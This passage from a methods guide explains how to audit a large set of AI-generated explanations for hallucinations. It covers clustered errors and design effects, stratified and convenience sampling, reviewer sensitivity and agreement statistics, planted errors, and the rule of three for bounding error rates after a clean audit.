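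*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that hallucinations in a real task were strongly concentrated in a minority of responses. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States and asked each tool five questions. One author checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence. Twelve responses (30%) contained hallucinations, usually several. Flawed responses averaged 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

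The paper's methods and results sections are inconsistent about whether ChatGPT or Gemini produced 10 responses and which produced 15, so the rates for those two tools are uncertain. Five errors rated "alarming" made up 14% of all errors, which implies a total of about 36, or 0.9 per response. If 36 errors had fallen independently across 40 responses, about 60% of the responses would have contained at least one, but only about 30% did.

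The team should therefore count flawed explanations directly instead of estimating their rate from the rate of false claims. Recording the number of false claims in each flawed explanation takes little extra work and shows how much the errors cluster in the same explanations.

### Explanations that fail together

Errors can also be correlated across whole items. When Hagar and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to compare two named documents, both tools hallucinated regardless of the size of the document collection, so the repeated runs added little information about how the tools handle other questions.

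The team could face the same problem if the model wrote its explanations in groups of ten, each group from one encyclopedia article. An error in the article might then appear in several explanations. A shared prompt template can have a similar effect. If every prompt asks why a city became the capital, the model may invent a cause when the real one is obscure.

Reading by group saves time because a reviewer who has looked up one article can check ten explanations against it. But if the team draws 100 articles at random and reads all ten explanations from each, it has read 1,000 explanations from only 100 articles.

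The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if knowing that one explanation is flawed gives no information about the others in its group, and 1 if every group is either entirely flawed or entirely sound. Let *p* be the true item rate, *n* the number of explanations read and *m* the number per group. A single explanation, scored 1 if flawed and 0 if sound, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The number of flawed explanations in a group has *m* such variances plus a contribution of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) from each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs in the group. Adding up the groups and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the observed rate:

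$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The term before the brackets is the variance for *n* independent explanations. The bracketed term is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent explanations that would give the same variance. For 100 groups of ten with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270.

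Larger groups make matters worse quickly. The table gives the effective sample size for 1,000 explanations:

| ρ | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 952 | 690 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 909 | 526 | 169 |
| 0.3 | 769 | 270 | 64 |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 20 |

The loss comes from drawing whole groups. If the team instead draws 1,000 explanations individually from all 200,000, the ordinary formula holds for the rate in that dataset, even though the dataset contains groups. Grouping would also matter if the team wanted to apply the result to future explanations based on new articles or templates.

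A value of 0.3 may look high, but real texts can exceed it. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 400 conversations from 2023, each with two chatbot answers. Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination, and these fell in 163 conversations. So 88 conversations had two flawed answers and 75 had one. Independent errors at that rate would have put two flawed answers in only about 39 conversations. If first and second answers are equally error-prone, ρ is the excess over independence divided by the variance of a single answer:

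$$\rho=\frac{88/400-0.314^2}{0.314\times 0.686}\approx 0.56$$

Some of this correlation may come from the labelling. One annotator labelled half of the conversations alone, and a strict annotator tends to be strict about both answers.

### The sepsis audit as ten groups

*Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* audited 1,517 events and found none fabricated. This large count is limited evidence about the whole corpus, because the events came from only ten of its 2,139 case reports, with between 99 and 222 events per report. Two models had processed the same ten reports, so many findings probably appear twice.

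With about 152 events per report, the effective sample size depends almost entirely on ρ, the correlation in fabrication between events from the same report. It would be about 600 if ρ were 0.01, about 180 if ρ were 0.05 and about 33 if ρ were 0.3. If fabrication depended only on the report, the effective sample size would be ten. People read 165 events, 53 of which came from a single report.

We cannot tell from an audit that found no errors which of these values is right, because estimating ρ means checking whether errors fall in the same groups more often than chance would predict. In the formula used for the chatbot conversations, both the numerator and the denominator would be zero. Resampling does not help either. The sepsis paper estimated uncertainty for other measures by repeatedly redrawing whole case reports, which preserves the grouping, but with ten error-free reports that method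 would return a fabrication rate of zero every time.

The upper bound from a clean audit also depends on the effective sample size. A team with a clean audit can take ρ from a similar audit that did find errors, or show the result for several values of ρ. It can also avoid needing ρ by reading one item per group. Checking 1,517 events from 1,517 different reports would have given much stronger evidence about the corpus, but reviewers would have had to open a new report for each event.

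The paper acknowledges that the result does not prove the full corpus is free of hallucinations. Each entry in the corpus pairs an event with a time, but the audit counted only the events. It therefore left out a more common error that the paper also identifies, which is attaching the wrong time to a real event.

### Drawing the sample

In a *simple random sample*, every possible set of 1,000 explanations is equally likely to be the one drawn. The procedure is short:

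1. Fix the final dataset, after any filtering, and number the explanations from 1 to 200,000.
2. Have a program put the numbers in random order, and record the seed (the starting value that lets someone else reproduce the order).
3. Read the first 1,000 explanations in that order, without swapping any out.

If the team later has time for 500 more, it continues down the same list.

A simple random sample can miss small topics. If 200 of the 200,000 explanations concern calendar reforms, the sample will contain one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A *stratified sample* prevents this. The team divides the dataset into non-overlapping parts, called strata, and draws a simple random sample from each.

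Topic is a sensible basis for strata because error rates can differ widely between topics. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 60% of answers in conversations about dates, time and calendars, and in 60% of those about maths and number problems, compared with 31.4% overall. These topic rates are rough, since 400 conversations spread over 24 topics leave about 17 per topic. How well known the subject is may matter as much. In a side experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models struggled with little-known artworks and papers but more often declined to answer when the work was invented. The team could separate famous places from obscure ones, or stratify by an automatic judge's flags.

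Suppose 120,000 of the explanations are about geography and 80,000 about history. Drawing 600 and 400 keeps the original proportions, and the plain share of flawed explanations estimates the overall rate. If the team instead draws 500 from each, it must weight the results. Say reviewers find 10 flawed geography explanations (2%) and 30 flawed history explanations (6%). The plain share is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, but history makes up only 40% of the dataset. The correct estimate is

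$$0.6\times 2\%+0.4\times 6\%=3.6\%$$

The draw within each stratum still has to be random. Ren and colleagues grouped conversations by the wording of the user's first question and gave each group its proportional share of the sample, 32 conversations for a group of 2,062. They then took the 32 nearest the group's centre, the most typical ones. Conversations that began with an unusual question could not be selected, so nobody can tell from the sample whether unusual questions produce more errors.

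### Texts with no chance of selection

A *convenience sample* consists of whatever is easiest to get, such as the first 1,000 explanations in the file. If the file begins with questions about capital cities, the audit measures only how well the model explains capital cities. Reading 10,000 explanations about capitals would make that measurement more precise, but it would still not show how well the model explains other topics.

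Filtering before the draw is harder to notice because the draw itself may be random. Suppose software removes 20,000 suspicious explanations and the team draws its sample from the other 180,000. If the team releases only those 180,000, the sample gives an estimate of the error rate in the text readers will get. Someone who runs the same model without the filter should expect a higher rate.

Ren and colleagues started with a million conversations and kept those in English with exactly two exchanges, no redacted names, no unsafe content and questions of ordinary length. That left about 48,000. They then dropped groups dominated by stories or computer code, which left 25,600, or 2.6% of the original million. Most of these choices were reasonable for a benchmark that people had to label by hand, but the 31.4% is a weak basis for statements about chatbot use in general, even for 2023.

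Some test sets are built from cases where errors are likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one, and expects both rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing conversations where older models failed may also favour the newer model, which will look better even if it makes just as many mistakes in different places. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of that gain could come from the selection.

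A published rate also needs its sample size. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that Astra's hallucination rate in the launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact setup. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items for the internal hallucination benchmark. A rate of 4.2% could be 21 errors in 500 responses or 420 in 10,000, and chance could shift the rate far more in the smaller test.

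Items can also drop out after the sample is drawn. Suppose reviewers skip 60 of the 1,000 explanations because the facts are too hard to check, and find 19 flawed explanations among the other 940, for a reported rate of 2.0%. The rate in the full sample would be 1.9% if all 60 skipped explanations were sound, and 7.9% if all were flawed. Hard-to-check explanations are probably less accurate than the rest, so replacing them with easier ones will usually make the dataset look better than it is. The team should keep them in the sample and report how many remain unresolved.

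The audit also needs a rule for counting refusals. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. If an older model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, and a newer one attempts 90 and gets 9 wrong, both have an error rate of 10% per answer, but the rate per question rises from 6% to 9%. If some of the 200,000 explanations say only that the model is unsure, they stay in the denominator as items without a false claim, and the team reports their number separately.

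After the audit, the team will naturally fix the errors that reviewers found in the 1,000 sampled explanations. The sample will then have a lower error rate than the other 199,000 explanations, which nobody has read. The best estimate for those is still the original rate, not the corrected one.

### A clean scan and a successful search

A random sample supports conclusions only about the texts it was drawn from. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, showed how much can lie outside those texts. They studied a small neural network that predicted whether one sentence followed from another and generated an explanation for each prediction, to find out whether the explanations contradicted each other. Given a sentence about a man snowboarding, the network generated "Snowboarding is done outside"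 to explain one prediction and "Snowboarding is not done outside" to explain another.

Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions both by hand and with an automated search. They read the explanations for the first 50 examples in the test set by hand and found no contradictions. This was a convenience sample, and it was also weaker than its size suggests, because a contradiction involves two explanations and most of the 1,225 possible pairs were about unrelated things. So they also read explanations that shared a subject, choosing subjects on which the automated search had found contradictions. They found none in a random 20 of the 1,150 explanations that mentioned "woman", or in the 16 about snowboarding.

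For each explanation, the search program wrote statements that would contradict it, for instance by deleting "not". A second network, trained to work backwards, then proposed an input that might lead the first network to produce one of those statements. The program fed this input to the first network and checked whether the contradiction appeared word for word.

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Some of the new inputs were garbled, such as one about a child "riding a helmet". Camburu and colleagues judged a random 100 of the distinct pairs and found the inputs realistic in 82%, which implies about 443 realistic contradictions among the 540.

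The results of the scan and the search do not conflict, because the scan covered explanations in the test set, while the search created new inputs designed to provoke errors. Reading all 9,824 original explanations would not have revealed the network's responses to those inputs. The search succeeded from 443 of 9,824 starting points (4.5%), which is a success rate for this search rather than an error rate. A better search might have found more.

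The method a team needs depends on what it will release. The 200,000 explanations are fixed, so no user input can produce a worse one, and a random sample represents what readers will see. If the team instead released the model as a public chatbot, users could type anything. A random sample of past conversations would still estimate how often ordinary users encounter an error, but it could easily miss inputs that reliably cause one.

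### One model, many rates

Even without hostile inputs, a model's error rate changes with the task and the tools it can use. The next table gives published rates for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and the fourth comes from the chart of ChatGPT traffic. The last three are Fan and colleagues' claim rates.

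| Texts | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts (long answers about concepts) | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact-Objects (long answers about specific things) | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT production traffic | 4.5% | – |
| HalluHard, legal cases | – | 46.9% |
| HalluHard, medical guidelines | – | 83.8% |
| HalluHard, research questions | – | 87.3% |

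The studies differ in their definitions as well as their texts. Fan and colleagues required a citation for every factual claim and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it, even if the claim was true. That explains part of the large gap. But in the first three rows, which compare the same model on the same test sets, turning off web access raised the hallucination rate by more than half on LongFact-Concepts and almost quadrupled it on the biographies.

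In HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. The largest drop was in medical guidelines, from 85.6% to 29.2%, but the rate in coding rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. A rate measured on explanations written with web search therefore can't be applied to a cheaper version without it, and the size of the difference is hard to predict.

Hallucination rates also change during a conversation. Fan and colleagues had a language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions after each opening one. In the three subjects that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later answers. The models received their earlier answers as input and sometimes repeated the mistakes in them. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell with each turn because conversations moved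 from a broad request to fixing a particular function.

These repeated mistakes also reduce the effective sample size. For each citation subject, Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims per model, drawn from 100 opening questions with up to 15 claims per conversation. They consider this enough for a reliable estimate, but if ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 5.2 and the 1,500 claims would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

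The team's dataset contains single answers, so its audit covers only those. If the team uses the same model in a tutoring app where students ask follow-up questions, it will need a new sample from those conversations, including the later turns.

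## How many errors human reviewers miss

Even a well-drawn sample gives too low a rate if reviewers overlook false claims in it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sampled explanations are flawed and reviewers flag 12 of them. The team then reports a hallucination rate of 1.2%, but the true rate in the sample is 2%. The reviewers' *sensitivity*, the share of flawed items that they flag, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The team sees only the 12 flagged items, so it needs another way to find out how many the reviewers missed.

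### What second checks have found

One way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss is to recheck texts they passed. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They used DeFacto, a dataset of summaries in which human annotators had explained any statement that the source did not support. The researchers took 1,150 summaries that the annotators had marked as flawed and 500 that the annotators had passed. After dropping 64 that were almost entirely invented, they rewrote the annotators' explanations as a list of 1,627 separate errors.

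They then told GPT-4o to propose as many further errors as it could, even if some were false alarms, and decided themselves which proposals were right. The count rose by 31%, from 1,627 errors to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed, 128 (25.6%) contained an error.

The true share may be higher. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 summaries because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real. One said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the space station, while the source said only that the time had come for him to depart. Their totals imply that 88 of the 181 came from the 500 passed summaries. If all 88 were flawed, the share would be 43%. They also acknowledge that they may have missed some errors. But they judged the summaries by faithfulness to the source, so some of the new errors may be true details that the team's audit would accept.

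The 25.6% is the share of *passed* summaries that were flawed. It is not the annotators' sensitivity, and neither is the remaining 74.4%. Sensitivity also depends on how many flawed items reviewers caught. Suppose that in two audits of 1,000 items every flag is right and 25.6% of the passed items are flawed:

| Items flagged | Items passed | Flawed items among those passed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
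| 700 | 300 | 77 | 700 / 777 = 90% |
| 100 | 900 | 230 | 100 / 330 = 30% |

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), models also helped to expose errors that human reviewers had missed. The researchers compared the human labels in two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, with the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers then adjudicated cases where the label and the two models did not all agree, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

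When both models disagreed with the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C (15 of 21) and 87% in SummEval (55 of 63). Both models flagged 44 summaries that had passed human review, and the adjudicators judged 43 of them hallucinated.

However, the adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons before they decided. This favored the models, because the original annotators had left only a label. The tie-breaking rule also favored the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five votes decided, and two of those votes came from the models. When both models opposed the label, one adjudicator's vote was enough to overturn it.

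A machine's suggestions can strongly influence people's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

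In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets, including the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled in 2020. A group of four models disagreed with the original label in 182 of the 640 examples. Two experts, who saw neither the original labels nor the models' labels, agreed with the models in 84 of those (46%). That share ranged from 28% to 62% across the datasets.

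These shares are lower than the ones Atasoy and colleagues found, but the models were older and the datasets were different, so hiding the labels may explain only part of the gap. The experts, judging blind, found 84 of the 640 labels (13%) wrong, including both false alarms and misses. They did not recheck examples where the models and the label agreed. If the team uses a model to suggest errors, reviewers should record their own verdict before they see its suggestions.

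### Why reviewers miss errors

Readers have trouble telling fluent falsehoods from true text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports an experiment with 81 participants in which fluent hallucinations scored 6.28 on average and true text scored 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of users who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. That sign is missing when a good explanation contains one wrong name, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that citations can also mask factual errors.

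Reviewers miss errors even when they have all the evidence. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people a picture for six seconds and then a machine-written sentence about it. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error, which the researchers had chosen to be clear. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. Their brain activity showed an early attention response to errors they caught, but not to errors they missed. This suggests that the missed errors never stood out enough to be examined. Telling reviewers to be careful may therefore catch fewer errors than requiring them to look up every date.

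Reviewers who don't look things up miss errors that a single search would expose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer who filed invented court cases nor the trial court caught them. The trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have also passed papers with fabricated references. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking an average of 70% of the text that AI tools drafted for them, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have skipped only the passages they considered safe, but an auditor who does that assumes those passages are free of errors, which the audit is supposed to test. A form that lists the categories of error helps, and one did help scientists who had overlooked faulty citations in a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues.

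The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that people judged news items less accurately after about 30 items. However, the paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, or about two each, which is inconsistent with the median of 12 it also reports. Tired participants also called more items fake, whereas a tired auditor seems more likely to let errors through. The study is therefore a weak basis for a 30-item limit, but short sessions are still sensible, since 30 explanations at five minutes each take two and a half hours. Reading in random order also helps, because it keeps the effects of fatigue from being concentrated in one topic.

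When people are looking for something rare, they come to expect not to find it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

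Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly increased the number of misses. If each person is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. With *p* = 48.9%, the majority finds 48.4% of the cancerous cells. If one flag from any of the three were enough, they would find 87%. The team should therefore send every explanation that at least one reviewer flagged to a second check.

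Classifying a cell is a quick visual judgment, so the effect may be weaker when reviewers look facts up. But flawed explanations may be much rarer than one in ten, and a reviewer who has found no flaws in 200 explanations has little reason to expect one in the next.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a test in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted errors, without knowing that any had been planted. All three noticed the ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed the security flaw, and nobody fully identified the logical contradiction. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is unsurprising. A geography teacher, for example, may pass a false claim about calendar reform because nothing about it looks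 worth checking.

### Why agreement does not prove detection

Audits often report how well reviewers agreed. When errors are rare, high agreement is almost guaranteed and says little about detection. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each read all 1,000 explanations and flag two, but not the same two:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 0 | 2 |
| **A passes** | 2 | 996 |

They agree on 996 explanations, or 99.6%, but on no error at all. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

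$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Each reviewer flags 0.2% of the explanations and passes the rest. If they did so at random, they would both flag an explanation with probability 0.002² and both pass it with probability 0.998². The sum of these is the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ = 0.996008. The observed agreement is slightly lower, at 0.996, so kappa is about −0.002.

Kappa is a useful warning here, but it is unstable when errors are rare. If the reviewers had agreed on one of their two flags, kappa would jump to 0.50. It can also be low for reviewers who agree on nearly everything, because it treats almost all their agreement as chance.

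The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another measure, AC1, to avoid that problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels, and π as the average share of items that the reviewers flag, the term is

$$p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

This becomes small when one label dominates. In the example π is 0.002, so *p*ₑ is about 0.004 and AC1 is 0.996. The next table compares the measures for several results from 1,000 explanations:

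| Flagged by both | Flagged by only one | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99.6% | −0.002 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 10 | 99.0% | 0.54 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 1 |

AC1 is higher for the pair of reviewers who had no flags in common than for the pair who had six. It avoids kappa's instability, but it still mostly measures agreement about the explanations that both reviewers passed, some of which may be flawed. If neither reviewer checks quotations, both will pass 15 explanations whose only errors are invented quotations, and AC1 will count these as 15 agreements.

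When neither reviewer flags any errors, AC1 is always 1, even if they didn't read the explanations. The team should publish the number of explanations that both reviewers flagged and the number that each flagged alone, so readers can see the overlap.

### Estimating misses from two reviewers' overlap

A team can also use the overlap to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flawed explanations and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common, and the team confirms them all. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flawed explanations.

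*Capture-recapture* is a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. In the audit, A's 12 explanations are the marked fish. B found 6 of those 12, which suggests that B's sensitivity is 50%. If B also found half of all the flawed explanations, B's 10 must be half of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\times n_B}{m}=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

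Here *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of flawed explanations each reviewer found, and *m* is the number both found. The estimated total is 20, including 4 that neither reviewer found. Reviewer A found 6 of B's 10, so A's sensitivity is about 60%. Together, the two found 16 of the estimated 20, or 80%.

The method assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. The reviewers must not discuss the explanations before both have finished. They must also not tend to miss the same errors, which is a much harder condition to meet. Suppose the sample contains 20 more flawed explanations whose plausible anecdotes neither reviewer thinks to check. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate 20, but the true number would be 40.

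Reviewers are likely to miss some of the same errors. Epping and colleagues argue that rarity biases people in the same direction, so they tend to miss the same things. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used a model to propose errors partly because they expected another round of human annotation to turn up few new ones. The estimate of 4 unseen errors is therefore better read as a minimum. But it could be too high if the reviewers specialise, for instance if A concentrates on dates and B on names, because they will then find few of the same errors.

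Small counts also make the estimate unstable. With an overlap of 5 instead of 6 it would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. When the reviewers have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. If they find no errors at all, all three counts are zero and the formula gives 0/0, whether the reviewers were careful or inattentive.

### Planted errors

A team can still measure sensitivity after a clean audit if it has put known errors among the explanations beforehand. The procedure adds about four hours of reading:

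1. Draw 50 explanations from outside the sample of 1,000 and make one claim in each of them false, for example by changing 1927 to 1937.
2. Have someone who is not a reviewer confirm that each new claim is false.
3. Mix the 50 into the 1,000 at random. Reviewers may know that some errors are planted, but not which ones or how many.
4. Count a planted error as found only if a reviewer identifies the altered claim.
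5. Leave the 50 altered explanations out of the hallucination rate and out of the released dataset.

If reviewers find 45 of the 50 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. If their true sensitivity were 78%, they would find 45 or more only about one time in 40. The interval narrows slowly with more planted errors. Finding 9 of 10 gives an interval of about 55% to nearly 100%, and finding 180 of 200 gives about 85% to 94%.

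An audit that finds no errors means little without an estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity, the probability that they notice an error when there is one. Suppose the sample contains five flawed explanations and misses are independent. Reviewers with a 90% chance of noticing each error would miss all five in about one in 100,000 audits, while reviewers with a 20% chance would miss all five in about a third of audits. The upper bound on the error rate therefore needs to be corrected for sensitivity.

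Step 2 matters because attempts to plant errors often fail. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues planted errors in clinical notes to test automatic judges, then used models to check the altered notes. Of the 402 pairs of altered and original notes in their first set, 182 (45%) failed the first check. In a later set, they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 44% of attempts failed, often because the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

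The team could easily make similar mistakes. If an explanation gives 1927 twice and the team changes only one of the dates, the explanation contradicts itself, which is easier to spot than a false date. If 5 of the 50 altered claims turn out to be true, reviewers who rightly pass them will appear to have missed 10% of the errors.

The main objection to the method is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A person asked to invent an error tends to choose something plainly wrong, while a language model's own mistakes are usually the most plausible continuation of the text. One remedy is to have models write the errors. For the Persian benchmark *PerHalluEval*, Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had three models each write a false version of an answer or summary, then kept the version GPT-4o picked as most believable. At least two of three human annotators still flagged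 3,829 of 4,000 false answers (96%) and 3,917 of 4,000 false summaries (98%).

Those percentages are a poor guide to an ordinary audit. Nearly every item was false, so someone who flagged everything would have scored 100%. The annotators also agreed closely, with an AC1 of 0.89 for answers and 0.91 for summaries, but again one label dominated. Hosseini and colleagues discarded the items that did not get two flags, and nobody can tell from the counts whether the annotators missed errors in them or the models had failed to write false text.

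Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work of 290 people on a labelling platform and told them after each of those images whether they were right. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. This is a reason to spread planted errors through the whole audit. A separate test packed with errors would measure how well reviewers work when they expect to find errors.

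The team could also plant natural errors from its pilot or earlier audits. These have the right style, but because somebody has already found them, they too are probably easier to find than the errors everyone missed. The 90% is best treated as an optimistic figure for natural errors.

The measured sensitivity of reviewers also depends on the kinds of error the team plants. Suppose half of the 50 planted errors are changed dates and half are invented quotations, and reviewers find all 25 dates but only 20 of the quotations, for a sensitivity of 90%. If most of the model's natural errors are invented quotations, the reviewers' sensitivity in the real audit is closer to 80%.

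## What a clean audit of a thousand explanations shows

Suppose the reviewers read all 1,000 explanations and find no false claims. The observed hallucination rate is zero, but the dataset may still contain errors, because a sample of 1,000 would probably miss a handful of flawed explanations among 200,000. The textbook margin of error doesn't reflect this uncertainty. It is 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*), where p̂ is the observed rate and *n* is the sample size, so it equals zero when p̂ = 0. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns medical researchers that the common approximate methods fail in this way when a study records no harmful events.

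### The upper bound and the rule of three

Assume for now that reviewers notice every error. If a share *p* of all the explanations is flawed, a random draw produces a sound one with probability 1 − *p*, and 1,000 draws produce only sound ones with probability (1 − *p*)^1000. This probability shrinks as *p* grows. The upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}=0.299\%$$

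In a dataset of 200,000, a clean audit is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 600 flawed explanations. The formula ignores that the team never draws the same explanation twice, and allowing for this lowers the upper limit to 597.

Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or 0.368%, which is about 740 explanations. The lower end is zero whatever the method, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but the team should state which method it used.

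There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides for a sample of *n* gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. Later writers usually credit it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Some surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

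The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound in small samples. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* gives the example of a proofreader who has read 20 pages without finding a typo. The rule puts the share of pages with a typo at no more than 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. For 1,000 explanations, the two bounds differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

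The next table shows how often an audit of 1,000 explanations would come out clean at various true rates:

| True hallucination rate | Flawed explanations in the dataset | Chance of a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 37% |
| 0.2% | 400 | 14% |
| 0.3% | 600 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.7% |

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the case in the last row to show that an observed rate of zero does not prove a true rate of zero. The rows above it matter more for the team. With 200 flawed explanations in the dataset, more than a third of such audits would find none of them.

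A clean audit of a thousand explanations is strong evidence against high hallucination rates but does little to distinguish between low ones. A clean result is about 150 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.6 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this argument about safety tests in which testers send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Kaur calculates that it takes 4,602 prompts with no harmful answers to shift the odds tenfold toward a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%.

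The formula also works in reverse. To rule out a rate *p*₀ at 95% confidence, the team needs a clean sample of at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*₀) explanations. Kaur gives the results for three rates, and the last column adds the reading time at five minutes each:

| Rate to rule out | Clean sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

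Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, used the same calculation to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients receive an added treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with that treatment is below 31%.
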